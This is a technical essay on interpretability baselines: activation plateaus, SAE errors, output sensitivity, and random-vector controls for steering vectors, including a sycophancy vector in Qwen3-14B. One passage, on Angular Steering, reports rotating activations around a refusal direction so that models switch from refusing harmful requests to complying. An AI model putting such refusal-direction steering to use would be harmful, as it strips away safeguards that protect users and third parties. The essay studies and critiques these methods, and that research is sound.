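### Plateaus around real activations

There is some evidence that models discard small changes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) gradually moved an early activation in GPT-2 small and measured the KL divergence of the output, which stayed low at first and then rose steeply. In one example, it barely changed until the activation had turned by 40 degrees. They call the flat part an activation plateau. When they started from a covariance-matched random point instead of a real activation, the output began to change immediately.

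Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these regions become better defined as training progresses and as models get larger. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer, which suggests many weak filters rather than one strong one. But plateaus don't prove that the model is correcting errors, because GPT-2 may behave strangely when it starts from activations it would never produce, as Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge.

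Heimersheim and Mendel also found that isotropic random directions disturbed the output much less than covariance-matched ones, so they rejected the isotropic baseline. Pushing toward another real activation affected the output at a shorter distance than pushing toward a covariance-matched random point. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found the same over 1,000 prompts. Late-layer activations changed fastest at an average distance of about 21 when the push was toward a real activation, and 26 when it was toward a random point. This looked like evidence that real activations differ from one another along directions the model is sensitive to.

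### Why subtracting the original activation spoils the comparison

Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this second comparison. They tested five kinds of perturbation at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. In the table, x is the original activation, u is a uniformly random direction, g is a covariance-matched random point, and r is a real activation from another token.

| Perturbation | Direction | Reflects the covariance of activations | Subtracts the original activation |
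|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | u | No | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | g − x | Yes | Yes |
| Real difference | r − x | Yes | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | g₁ − g₂ | Yes | No |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | Yes | No |

Moving a fraction a of the way from x to r gives (1 − a)x + ar, which adds some of r but also shrinks the original activation x. The shared mean cancels in r − x. If the two activations' deviations from that mean are unrelated and equally long, r − x has a cosine of −0.71 with the original activation's deviation. Half of its squared length therefore goes into erasing what the model had computed for that token, which a mixture does not tend to do.

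Erasing information seems to do more damage than adding it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had already found that removing an active SAE feature affects a model much more than doubling it. In Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, both kinds of difference changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures. With mixtures, real activations had almost the same effect as covariance-matched points, so the apparent advantage of real directions had probably come largely from the subtraction. Heimersheim added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in that result. The comparison by Giglemiani and colleagues has the same weakness, since both of its directions subtract the original.

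Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment. SAE errors again changed the output much more than isotropic vectors of the same length. But the effects of both kinds of mixture were generally much closer to that of the SAE errors, and at layer 6 the covariance-matched mixture had nearly the same effect. They concluded that SAE errors are not pathologically large when the baseline is more realistic. They could not explain why the match varied considerably from layer to layer. Their figures are averages over tokens, and the pattern was less clear in the individual curves they examined.

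The mixture may be slightly too harmless as a baseline, because an SAE error subtracts part of the original activation. If the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as in an ordinary projection, the share of the error's squared length that lies along the original activation equals the share of the original's squared length that the SAE missed. That share is 15% for an SAE that misses 15%, compared with about 50% for a difference direction and close to zero for a mixture. The right baseline is probably between the two, but nearer to the mixture.

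Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions still changes GPT-2's predictions as much as Gurnee found. But under the new baseline, these errors are not, in general, much worse than noise that varies along the same axes as the activations. SAE errors are still systematic in at least one respect. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that the size of a small SAE's error on a token is a good predictor of the size of a larger SAE's error on the same token.

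Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output rather than its activations. These SAEs typically make long errors that have little effect on the output. When they stretched the errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of around 50 and then rose sharply. So even a long error can have little effect on the output, depending on its direction.

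### Do models treat concept directions differently?

A direction can have a large effect without corresponding to anything the model represents. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, therefore designed a test that doesn't depend on the effect's size. They measured how far they had to push along each of two directions to leave the plateau, then pushed along mixtures of the two. If the model filters out everything except its own features, a mixture of two features should need a longer push than either feature alone.

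An exponent p summarizes the results. When p = 2, mixtures leave the plateau at the same distance as the pure directions, after adjusting for any difference between the two. A higher p means mixtures must be pushed farther to leave it. In Gemma-2-9B, mean-difference directions for concepts such as gender, sentiment and language had an average p of 2.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.29 to 2.62. The strictest control, the average of 30 differences between randomly paired activations, gave 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10). Isotropic directions and principal components both gave 2.03. The result for concept directions held in five other models.

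This is better evidence for a filter tuned to features than the earlier comparisons, because the result holds against a control with the right covariance. But the effect is modest. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two directions needs a push only about 6% longer than a pure direction does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think that the true exponent is higher and that their directions are imperfect estimates of the model's features. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell toward 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features. They also report preliminary signs that some directions with a high p don't otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent can't identify a feature by itself.

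### Directions that the output ignores

The other possible explanation is that the output depends on only part of the space. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, derive an approximation for small perturbations. If δ is the change in the activations, then

KL ≈ ½ δᵀKδ, with K = JᵀFJ

J describes how the scores of all possible next tokens respond to small changes in the activations. F converts changes in the scores into changes in the predicted probabilities p, and equals diag(p) − ppᵀ. There is no term linear in δ because KL divergence has its minimum at δ = 0.

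K plays the same role for sensitivity as the covariance matrix does for variance, so a push of length ε in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions gives an average KL divergence of ½ε² tr(K)/d. Suppose the output is equally sensitive to 40 directions in a 4,096-dimensional layer and insensitive to the rest. A random push then causes, on average, about 1% of the KL divergence caused by an equally long push within those 40 directions, and nearly all random pushes have an effect close to that average.

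In open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, Mudarisov and colleagues compared perturbations of equal length inside and outside the most sensitive subspace. The effects differed by orders of magnitude at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened toward the end of the network. The effective number of sensitive directions, measured by the participation ratio of K, stayed far below the width of the model. Some difference was expected because they used K to choose the directions, but the size of the gap is still informative because they measured it by running the models with perturbed activations rather than deriving it from the formula.

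A random vector of equal length is therefore a weak control for any direction to which the output is sensitive. Some researchers instead match perturbations by the KL divergence they cause in the output. But this measure can miss internal effects because, as Guda points out, a direction can play a real role in the model's computation while barely changing its output.

### Does variance explain sensitivity?

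Lee and Heimersheim's result suggests that models are more sensitive to the directions in which their activations vary most. But work from 2026 shows that a direction's variance can be a poor guide to the model's sensitivity to it, so a covariance-matched baseline may not be enough for every test of sensitivity.

Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, shrank models by removing directions from the residual stream. An existing method, SliceGPT, removes the directions with the smallest average squared projection, which is the variance if the mean is zero. Thrash and colleagues point out that the damage from removing a direction depends on this quantity multiplied by the output's sensitivity to the direction. When they kept the size of the error fixed in Llama 3.2 3B and changed only its direction, directions with a higher estimated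 sensitivity generally gave a larger KL divergence. Taking sensitivity into account also improved the pruning. When they removed 10% of the dimensions from Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence was 0.40, compared with 0.75 for SliceGPT. In Mistral 7B, it fell only from 0.19 to 0.17.

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured curvature, which is how sharply a loss based on the probability of a target word bends as a steering vector changes. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, they compared the subspace spanned by the 15 directions of highest curvature with the one spanned by the top 15 principal components. They found the closest pair of directions between the two subspaces, then the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on, and averaged the 15 cosines. The average was 0.077, which they describe as comparable to two random subspaces.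 They conclude that high-variance and high-curvature directions are geometrically distinct.

The overlap is somewhat above the isotropic baseline used in this comparison. Two uniformly random 15-dimensional subspaces of this space would have an average cosine of about 0.055, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0043. The observed value is 40% higher, a difference of at least five standard deviations. The average is also consistent with a single strong connection. If 14 of the pairs were at chance level, the remaining pair could have a cosine of around 0.4.

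As in the motor cortex study, the covariance-matched null predicts much more overlap. If the top 15 components hold half the variance, a direction drawn with the activations' covariance has about half its squared length in the span of those components, for a cosine of about 0.7. An average of 0.077 would be extremely low by that standard. The stronger baseline therefore supports the main conclusion that the most sensitive directions are not simply the ones with the most variance, but the result doesn't show that sensitivity and variance are completely unrelated.

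Noise could also have lowered the overlap, but Azizi and colleagues have something close to a positive control. They estimated the high-curvature subspace in Llama-3.1-8B with two different loss functions, and the two estimates had a cosine of 0.61. However, they compared curvature with variance in only one setting, where the highest curvature was only 1.7 times the 16th highest, the smallest ratio among their 36 combinations of model, task and layer. The cutoff at 15 directions was therefore fairly arbitrary, and a slightly different sample of prompts might have given a different subspace.

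These findings are compatible with Lee and Heimersheim's, because matching the covariance can make random vectors more disruptive on average and still miss the directions to which the output is most sensitive. In the earlier four-dimensional example, the axes had variances of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Suppose the output's sensitivities to them are 4, 8, 1 and 1. Covariance-matched directions then have an average sensitivity of about 4.2, compared with 3.5 for uniformly random ones, even though the most sensitive axis is not the one with the most variance.

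Guda reports another near-right angle, between the direction most closely tied to the model's prediction and the main axes of variance. It is 83.8 degrees on one set of prompts and 85.8 degrees on another. Whether this is evidence of separation depends on how many axes the angle refers to. For a single axis in a 4,096-dimensional layer, the cosine of 83.8 degrees, 0.108, would be about seven standard deviations above chance, so the direction would be unusually close to the axis. But a random direction also has a cosine of about 0.108 with the subspace spanned by 48 axes.

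An isotropic baseline is more useful when the subspace is large. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) measures how much of the squared length of trained steering vectors lies in the top 10% of principal components. A uniformly random vector would have 10% there, but the trained vectors had only 1% to 2%. Because chance is well above zero, this low share shows that the trained vectors mostly avoid the directions of highest variance.

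## What does a steering vector show by beating random vectors?

A steering vector can easily beat a random vector of equal length, because adding the random vector barely changes the model's output. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by lengthening the random vector until it changes the output as much as the steering vector does. Luo and colleagues built their SteerCheck audit on this idea, and found that beating even the lengthened random vector shows less than it seems to.

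Their main case is a mean-difference direction that steers Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. They added it at layer 28 and tested the model on 128 questions, each with one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic answer. The score for each question is the non-sycophantic answer's logit minus the sycophantic answer's. Steering raised the score by an average of 4.23, and steering with the opposite vector lowered it by 3.90.

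For comparison, they drew 320 vectors from each of three null distributions: isotropic directions, random combinations of the top eight principal components, and sign-randomized directions. They fixed the tests and thresholds before seeing the results, but decided only afterwards to analyse the cosines.

### Why equal length is not an equal dose

Luo and colleagues adjusted each vector's strength so that all the vectors changed the model's output by about the same amount. They did this on a separate set of neutral prompts, where the steered model's next-token probabilities over 16 tokens had an average KL divergence of 0.09 to 0.11 from the unsteered ones. They didn't use sycophancy scores for this, so the adjustment couldn't favour one vector over another.

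The small-perturbation formula explains why equal lengths would not have been enough. For c times a unit vector v, it gives

KL ≈ ½c² vᵀKv

where K is again the matrix of the output's sensitivities. If vᵀKv is 100 for one direction and 1 for another, the second vector has to be ten times as long to cause the same KL divergence.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure how uneven K is. In GPT-2 Small, its largest eigenvalue is around ten million times its smallest, and its effective rank is between 2% and 17% of the 768 dimensions. At the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the effective rank is below 0.2% of 4,096, or about eight directions. (For these larger models, they approximated K with only 50 directions, so the figure could not have exceeded 50.)

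Solving the formula for c, and multiplying by the rate at which a behaviour score s rises along v, gives the effect at a fixed KL divergence:

Δs ≈ c (v · ∇s) = √(2 KL) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀKv)

The gradient ∇s points in the direction in which s rises fastest. A test of specificity should fix the KL divergence, so that it compares how much each vector changes the behaviour for the same amount of disturbance.

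A learned steering vector beats random vectors less often when they are matched to it by KL divergence instead of by length. Raj tested random vectors of the same length as the learned vector, and random vectors whose KL divergence on prompts about other behaviours was within 10% of the learned vector's. The learned vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random effects in 96% of settings when matched by length, and in 84% when matched by KL divergence.

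Matching the dose on neutral prompts removes most of the advantage that a steering vector gets simply from lying in a sensitive part of the space, though the doses may still differ on the questions used to measure sycophancy.

### One vector against three nulls

The table shows how the three nulls compared with the steering vector's effect of 4.23. The p-values include Holm's correction.

| Null | Standard deviation of cosine with steering vector | Draws with a cosine of at least 0.5 | 95th percentile of effects | Draws with a larger effect than the steering vector | p | Verdict at 0.01 |
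|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | Pass |
| Sign-randomized | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | Fail |

The isotropic spread matches the 1/√d law for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B. If the steering vector lay entirely within the top eight components, the standard deviation for random vectors drawn from those components would be 1/√8, or 0.354. The observed 0.338 implies that about 90% of the steering vector's squared length lies there, so this null samples the small part of the space that contains most of the steering vector.

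Luo and colleagues also tested whether steering backfires on some questions. They took the seventh-lowest of the 128 changes in score, roughly the fifth percentile. For the steering vector it was −1.5, so at least seven questions moved 1.5 or more toward the sycophantic answer, even though the average change was 4.23. The vector failed this test against all three nulls, and nearly all the isotropic vectors did better. Luo and colleagues had not measured how large an advantage the test can detect, so they treat the result as a failure to establish an advantage, not as evidence against one.

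### A cosine of zero with a quarter of the effect

The isotropic vectors had an average cosine of −0.0007 with the steering vector, yet they raised the score by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the steering vector's effect. A direction can therefore be almost perpendicular to a steering vector and still change the same behaviour.

The small-perturbation formula can't account for this average. It gives v and −v opposite effects, and an isotropic draw is equally likely to be either, so the effects should average to zero. The 1.12 must come from a non-linear part of the model's response that keeps its sign when the vector is reversed. For example, if the unsteered model strongly prefers the sycophantic answer, any disturbance that weakens that preference will raise the score.

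Nearly all of the steering vector's effect depends on which way it points. The vector has an effect of 4.23, and the opposite vector has an effect of −3.90. The average of the two, 0.17, is the part that doesn't depend on the vector's sign, and half their difference, 4.07, is the part that reverses. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that 26.5% of the steering vector's effect is generic.

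Raj's KL-matched random vectors had average effects of only 0.000 to 0.014 in the four models, measured as changes in probability. These averages don't necessarily conflict with a generic shift of 26.5%, because Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted a change as a gain if it went in the intended direction. A random vector that always makes a model slightly more sycophantic scores a small gain when the aim is to increase sycophancy and a small loss when the aim is to reduce it, and these cancel in the average.

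Such shifts can be noticeable in the text. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some larger Qwen models drifted substantially toward English when researchers added random vectors of equal length, although directions learned to control the language worked better. A researcher who steers in only one direction should compare the result with random vectors, not zero, and also try the opposite vector.

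### How much alignment does an effect need?

Luo and colleagues used the random seed to reconstruct all 960 null vectors exactly. They grouped the vectors by their cosine with the steering vector and averaged the effects in each group.

| Average cosine | Vectors | Average effect | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.883 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.491 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
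| −0.123 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| −0.001 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.120 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.299 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.491 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.689 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.900 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1 (steering vector) | 1 | 4.23 | 100% |

Among the sign-randomized vectors, the effect had a rank correlation of 0.94 with cosine similarity to the steering vector, so it clearly depends on direction. But vectors with a cosine near 0.30, about 73 degrees from the steering vector, still had an average effect of 3.07. That is 73% of the steering vector's effect and well above 2.35, the 95th percentile for isotropic vectors. A researcher who had started with one of these vectors would usually have beaten the random baseline too, so beating random vectors doesn't single out the chosen direction.

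The 73% overstates how interchangeable these directions are. All three nulls are symmetric, so we can pair groups with opposite cosines and, as before, separate the part of the effect that reverses when the direction is flipped from the part that doesn't. The part that reverses is about 15% of the steering vector's at a cosine of 0.12, 53% at 0.49 and 93% at 0.9, which is nearly proportional to the cosine. The part that doesn't reverse is about 1.7, 1.4 and 0.4 at the same cosines. So at a cosine of 0.30, probably less than half the effect comes from overlap with the steering vector, and the rest is a generic shift. Averaging over both signs for every vector, as Raj did, would make the comparison more discriminating.

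The refusal direction has a cosine of 0.08 with the researcher's sycophancy vector. If the sycophancy vector had the same profile, steering along the refusal direction would produce nearly half the effect of steering along the sycophancy direction, and most of that effect would also appear with perpendicular vectors.

Luo and colleagues also built vectors with known cosines to the gradient ∇s. The steering vector's cosine with the gradient was 0.154, which is 11 standard deviations above chance but low enough that many other directions could work equally well. Vectors with a cosine of 0.20 had an average effect of 4.27, slightly more than the steering vector's. A cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough to match the strongest of the 320 isotropic vectors.

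There is also a mathematical reason why outputs can't identify a unique vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if moving along some direction v₀ doesn't change the output, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, at least for small steps. KL matching makes such vectors even harder to tell apart. Suppose a vector has a cosine of 0.30 with v, and the rest of it lies only in directions that don't affect the output. KL matching will make it 3.3 times as long as v, and it will then reproduce v's whole effect.

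Their experiments are less convincing than the argument. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed trait scores by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations in two models, but models respond weakly to most random vectors anyway. In another test, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar scores, but this would also happen if neither vector had much effect at the strength tested.

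A mean difference usually isn't the most efficient choice either. Wang and colleagues used K to calculate the direction that changes a verb's form with the least disturbance to other predictions. For the same change, mean-difference vectors typically caused 1.4 times as much unwanted KL divergence in GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times in Qwen3-8B.

A steering vector can beat a random vector and still have a weaker effect than other structured vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors extracted from a model performing a particular task, all with equal length. In a Qwen model, the target task's vector had a normalized effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector, but three other structured vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. Without those three, the effect would have looked specific to the target task's vector.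 In a Llama model, the target vector's effect was 0.824, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.085.

### Why random signs produce near-copies

A quarter of the sign-randomized vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the steering vector, and almost 5% had a cosine of at least 0.9, even though random signs are supposed to destroy the contrast that defines the vector. Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage.

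To see how it happens, let dᵢ be the difference in activations for the i-th of n contrast pairs, u the direction of the average difference, and pᵢ = dᵢ · u the part of each difference that lies along u. A sign-randomized vector is

w = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Its component along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. When we square this sum, the cross terms average zero because the signs are independent, so its typical size is rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms is the root mean square. By the same reasoning, the typical length of w is rms(|dᵢ|)/√n. The cosine between w and u is the component divided by the length, so its standard deviation is about

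A = rms(pᵢ) / rms(|dᵢ|)

The factors of √n cancel, so collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the leakage. Suppose each difference has a length of 10 and a component of 6 along u. With 100 pairs, the sign-randomized vector has a typical length of 1 and a typical component of 0.6 along u. With 10,000 pairs, these fall to 0.1 and 0.06, so the typical cosine is still 0.6. The sign-randomized vectors do get shorter, but KL matching stretches them to full strength.

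For the Qwen3-14B vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured standard deviation of 0.577. Luo and colleagues also calculated A for three sets of contrast pairs at seven layers each, in two related Qwen models. The correlation between A and the simulated spread was 0.979. The spread ranged from 0.440 to 0.921, so leakage was substantial in all 21 cases. The approximation depends on the length of w staying close to its typical value, and it is less accurate when the differences vary greatly in length. Calculating A requires only the stored activations, so researchers can check for leakage before steering.

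A is large when the differences point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that this agreement is associated with more successful steering. The vectors most likely to work are therefore also the ones that sign randomization copies most closely. This may help explain why sign randomization was the hardest null to beat in Raj's study, where learned vectors exceeded its 97.5th percentile in only 72.5% of settings.

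### A valid test can still fail to discriminate

The p-value of 0.016 is still correct despite leakage. The test is valid no matter how similar the draws are, as long as the pairs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the members of a pair would make no difference if the null were true.

Validity limits the test's false positives but doesn't determine its power, which is how often it detects a real effect. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same distinction for permutation tests in general. It derives validity from exchangeability, while power depends on choosing a statistic that captures the expected departure from exchangeability. Here, many of the null vectors share much of the steering vector's direction and therefore much of its effect.

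The four sign-randomized vectors that beat the steering vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. If only two had beaten it, the steering vector would have passed. So the failure shows that the vector isn't reliably stronger than its own near-copies, which is a much narrower conclusion than that its effect has nothing to do with sycophancy. (The researcher can't repair the test by discarding the near-copies. The original vector always has a cosine of 1 with itself, so it would no longer be exchangeable with the draws that remained.)

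The vectors whose cosine with the gradient is known give a rough idea of the test's power. Luo and colleagues used 100 draws per null and counted a vector as detected if it beat the 95th percentile of all three nulls. They detected vectors with a cosine of 0.20 but not those with 0.15, which is about the steering vector's cosine, so the combined test can evidently miss an effect of this size.

They also ran positive controls to check whether any vector could pass the full test, including the requirement for the worst-affected questions. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. A vector meant to reduce toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. Each control used 512 test items and 999 draws per null.

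These passes show that the procedure can give a positive result, but they don't fully calibrate the sycophancy test. The controls randomized signs differently, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. If all the differences have the same component along u, balanced signs cancel it completely, whereas independent signs leave a random remainder. The balanced null therefore probably has less leakage and is easier to beat. The original labelling, in which every sign is positive, also isn't one of the balanced arrangements, so the usual guarantee for the p-value doesn't strictly apply.

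The three passes are also fragile. Luo and colleagues asked what would happen if the signs were not quite equally likely, using a measure called Γ. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) explains that Γ allows one sign to have a probability of up to Γ/(1 + Γ). At Γ = 1.10 this limit is 0.524 instead of 0.5, and under worst-case assumptions all three passes become failures.

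### Did the effect carry over to new questions?

A vector can beat random vectors on one set of questions and have little effect on another. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment in three models with 1,024 items derived from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised the score by 0.37 and the opposite vector lowered it by 0.90. DeepSeek-V2-Lite failed both main tests. In Gemma-3-27B, the score moved the wrong way, by −0.13. Steering did not reliably improve accuracy in any of the three models.

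Another experiment tested whether the vectors make models more truthful or just more contrary. It used 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user is wrong and another in which the user is right. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen and DeepSeek with two scoring methods each. In all four combinations, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result sycophancy studies would normally report. But in three of them, it also lowered the score for the correct answer when the user was right, by more than the margin set in advance. This is what we'd expect from a vector that makes the model disagree with users in general. In the remaining combination, Qwen's accuracy with mistaken users went from 79.7% to 78.1%, so the better scores didn't produce more correct answers.

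Xu and Sun's objection to random controls applies here, because a vector for contradicting users would beat random vectors on a sycophancy test just as a vector for truthfulness would.

Human raters also judged free-form answers. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of factually correct answers by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek but by less than two in Qwen, although Qwen had given the clearer results in multiple-choice tests. A large change in logits therefore does not reliably predict what a model will write.

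A steering vector's advantage over random vectors can also come partly from the format of the answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length and reports a standardized effect of 4.94. When the researchers reversed the coding of the answers, the effect fell to zero. The effect would have stayed the same if the vector influenced only the answer's meaning, and reversed if it influenced only the answer's code. The result of zero suggests that the two influences were about equally strong and cancelled out. The original effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across the random vectors, so testing more of them would not have exposed the problem. The Qwen3-14B sycophancy vector may have a similar weakness, because one side of its contrast pairs always began with "No" and the other with "Yes".

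The profile of alignment and effect rests on narrower evidence than the rest of the audit. It comes from one behaviour, one layer and one model. Luo and colleagues observed the cosines instead of assigning them, and the groups contain different mixtures of the three nulls. Another model might need much more alignment, or less, to produce 73% of an effect.

### Random planes in Angular Steering

Random directions have almost no effect in some experiments. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) steered models by rotating activations instead of adding a vector to them. They chose a plane containing a refusal direction and rotated the part of each activation in that plane to a chosen angle, leaving the rest unchanged. As they moved the angle around the full circle in 10-degree steps, models went from refusing harmful requests to complying with them and back again.

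Vu and Nguyen steered six models in a plane spanned by two random directions. Five barely responded, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, changed erratically and often produced incoherent text. Vu and Nguyen take this as evidence that steering needs a meaningful, well-aligned plane.

That is probably true, but rotating in the random plane changes activations far less. On average, a random plane in d dimensions contains 2/d of an activation's squared length, so the part available for rotation is about √(2/d) of the activation's length. In the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, this is 2.4%, so even a half-turn moves the activation by only 4.7% of its length. The learned plane contains a direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ consistently, so the same rotation can move activations much further. Vu and Nguyen rotate before every attention and MLP block, so small changes can accumulate,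 but they don't match the total size of the change between the two planes.

The weak response therefore has two possible causes. The random plane is nearly perpendicular both to the directions that affect refusal and to the activation itself, so the rotation hardly changes the activation. SteerCheck removes the second cause by strengthening random vectors until they disturb the output as much as the learned vector does. The strengthened vectors produced a quarter of the learned vector's effect.

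Vu and Nguyen also tried steering in a plane spanned by the refusal direction and a random direction. Most models became harder to control, but Qwen2.5-7B still responded well, and Llama-3.2-3B responded clearly at shifted angles. This suggests that the refusal direction alone provides much of the control in at least some models.

A fairer random control would use a plane spanned by the activation and a random direction. The whole activation would then lie in the plane, and the researcher could increase the angle until the KL divergence on neutral prompts matched that of the learned rotation.

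## How can the stronger baselines mislead?

A covariance-matched null raises the scores expected by chance, which usually makes it a better baseline than uniformly random directions. But it can raise them so far that even a real relation doesn't stand out, and a researcher may then report "no relation" from a test that could not have detected one.

### When every random draw points the same way

Reblitz-Richardson ran into this problem while testing whether a model's refusal direction is related to its representation of right and wrong. One null distribution consisted of the absolute cosines between random vectors drawn with the same covariance as the activations. In OLMo-3-7B, the 95th percentile of these cosines was 0.26, close to the 0.30 that the 1/√PR law predicts. It was 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B.

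Llama and Qwen, but not OLMo, have massive coordinates at the token positions in question. Suppose one coordinate of a vector is about 10 or −10, and the others together have a length of 1. Any two such vectors point almost exactly along that coordinate's axis, in the same or opposite directions, so their absolute cosine is about 0.99.

Two learned directions then have to be almost identical to exceed the null. In Qwen, a mean-difference direction for ethics and one for moral content had an absolute cosine of 0.90, which is far larger than uniformly random directions would give but still below 0.995. We learn little about ethics from either comparison, because the massive coordinate probably accounts for most of the cosine.

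Projections onto a subspace can saturate too, depending on how much of the massive coordinate the subspace contains. If every draw points along one axis, its projection is about the same as that of the axis itself. For Reblitz-Richardson's moral subspace, the 95th percentile was 0.92 in Qwen but only 0.36 in Llama, so in Llama the null was nearly useless for cosines but still usable for projections.

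The main repair is to standardize each coordinate and recompute both the directions and the null in the rescaled space. Reblitz-Richardson estimates the standard deviations from matching token positions, leaving out the tokens with massive activations. Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the analysis on OLMo, which needed no repair, to check that rescaling doesn't create results by itself, and reached the same verdict with raw and standardized activations.

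An alternative to standardization is to remove every coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance, but the two methods can disagree. In one test, the refusal direction had a projection of 0.20 onto the moral subspace after standardization, compared with 0.10 for the controls. After the dominant dimensions were removed, the projection was 0.21 for refusal and 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. The refusal projection hardly changed, so the opposite results came entirely from the baseline. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment to the null can settle such a case, and that the researcher has to measure at a different token or with a different prompt format. Standardization also shrinks a strong coordinate even if that coordinate carries the concept.

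### Known members that score no better than chance

Standardization does little at the decision token, where the participation ratio is low because thousands of coordinates vary together.

Reblitz-Richardson's moral subspace is the span of three mean-difference directions, each from a different dataset of moral and neutral texts. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson projected each direction onto the span of the other two. If the method works, these projections should be clearly higher than chance. At OLMo's decision token they were 0.40 to 0.47, while the 95th percentile for covariance-matched random vectors was 0.557. A low projection for refusal therefore wouldn't have shown that refusal lies outside the moral subspace, because the projections of directions known to be moral weren't clearly above chance either.

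We can estimate the chance level from the participation ratio. The average squared projection of a covariance-matched vector onto a subspace is the share of the variance that the subspace holds. A single direction drawn from the data holds about 1/PR of the variance, so k such directions, if they are nearly perpendicular, hold about k/PR. The typical projection is therefore about

√(k/PR)

With k = 3 and a PR of 14.7, the formula gives 0.45. For uniformly random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the corresponding value is √(3/4,096), or 0.027. The 0.45 is a typical value and 0.557 is a 95th percentile, so the two are compatible but don't precisely confirm each other.

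Standardization lowered the null only from 0.557 to 0.52, because this token has no outlier to remove.

The comparison is probably biased slightly against the moral directions, since each of them projects onto two directions while the null appears to use all three. The formula gives a chance level 18% lower for two dimensions than for three, which would put the cutoff at about 0.45, within the control's range instead of above it. Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion still holds after this correction, because a control whose range includes the cutoff is too close to chance to validate the test.

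The companion paper *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the same check at other positions, including the text that reasoning models write before they answer.

| Model and position | Projection of moral directions | Covariance-matched null | Control above null? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, decision token | 0.40 to 0.47 | 0.557 | No |
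| OLMo-3-Think, reasoning text | 0.22 | 0.40 | No |
| OLMo-3-Think, instruction token | 0.40 | 0.15 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning text | 0.57 | 0.64 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B, instruction token | 0.46 | 0.32 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B, decision token | 0.53 | 0.48 | Yes |

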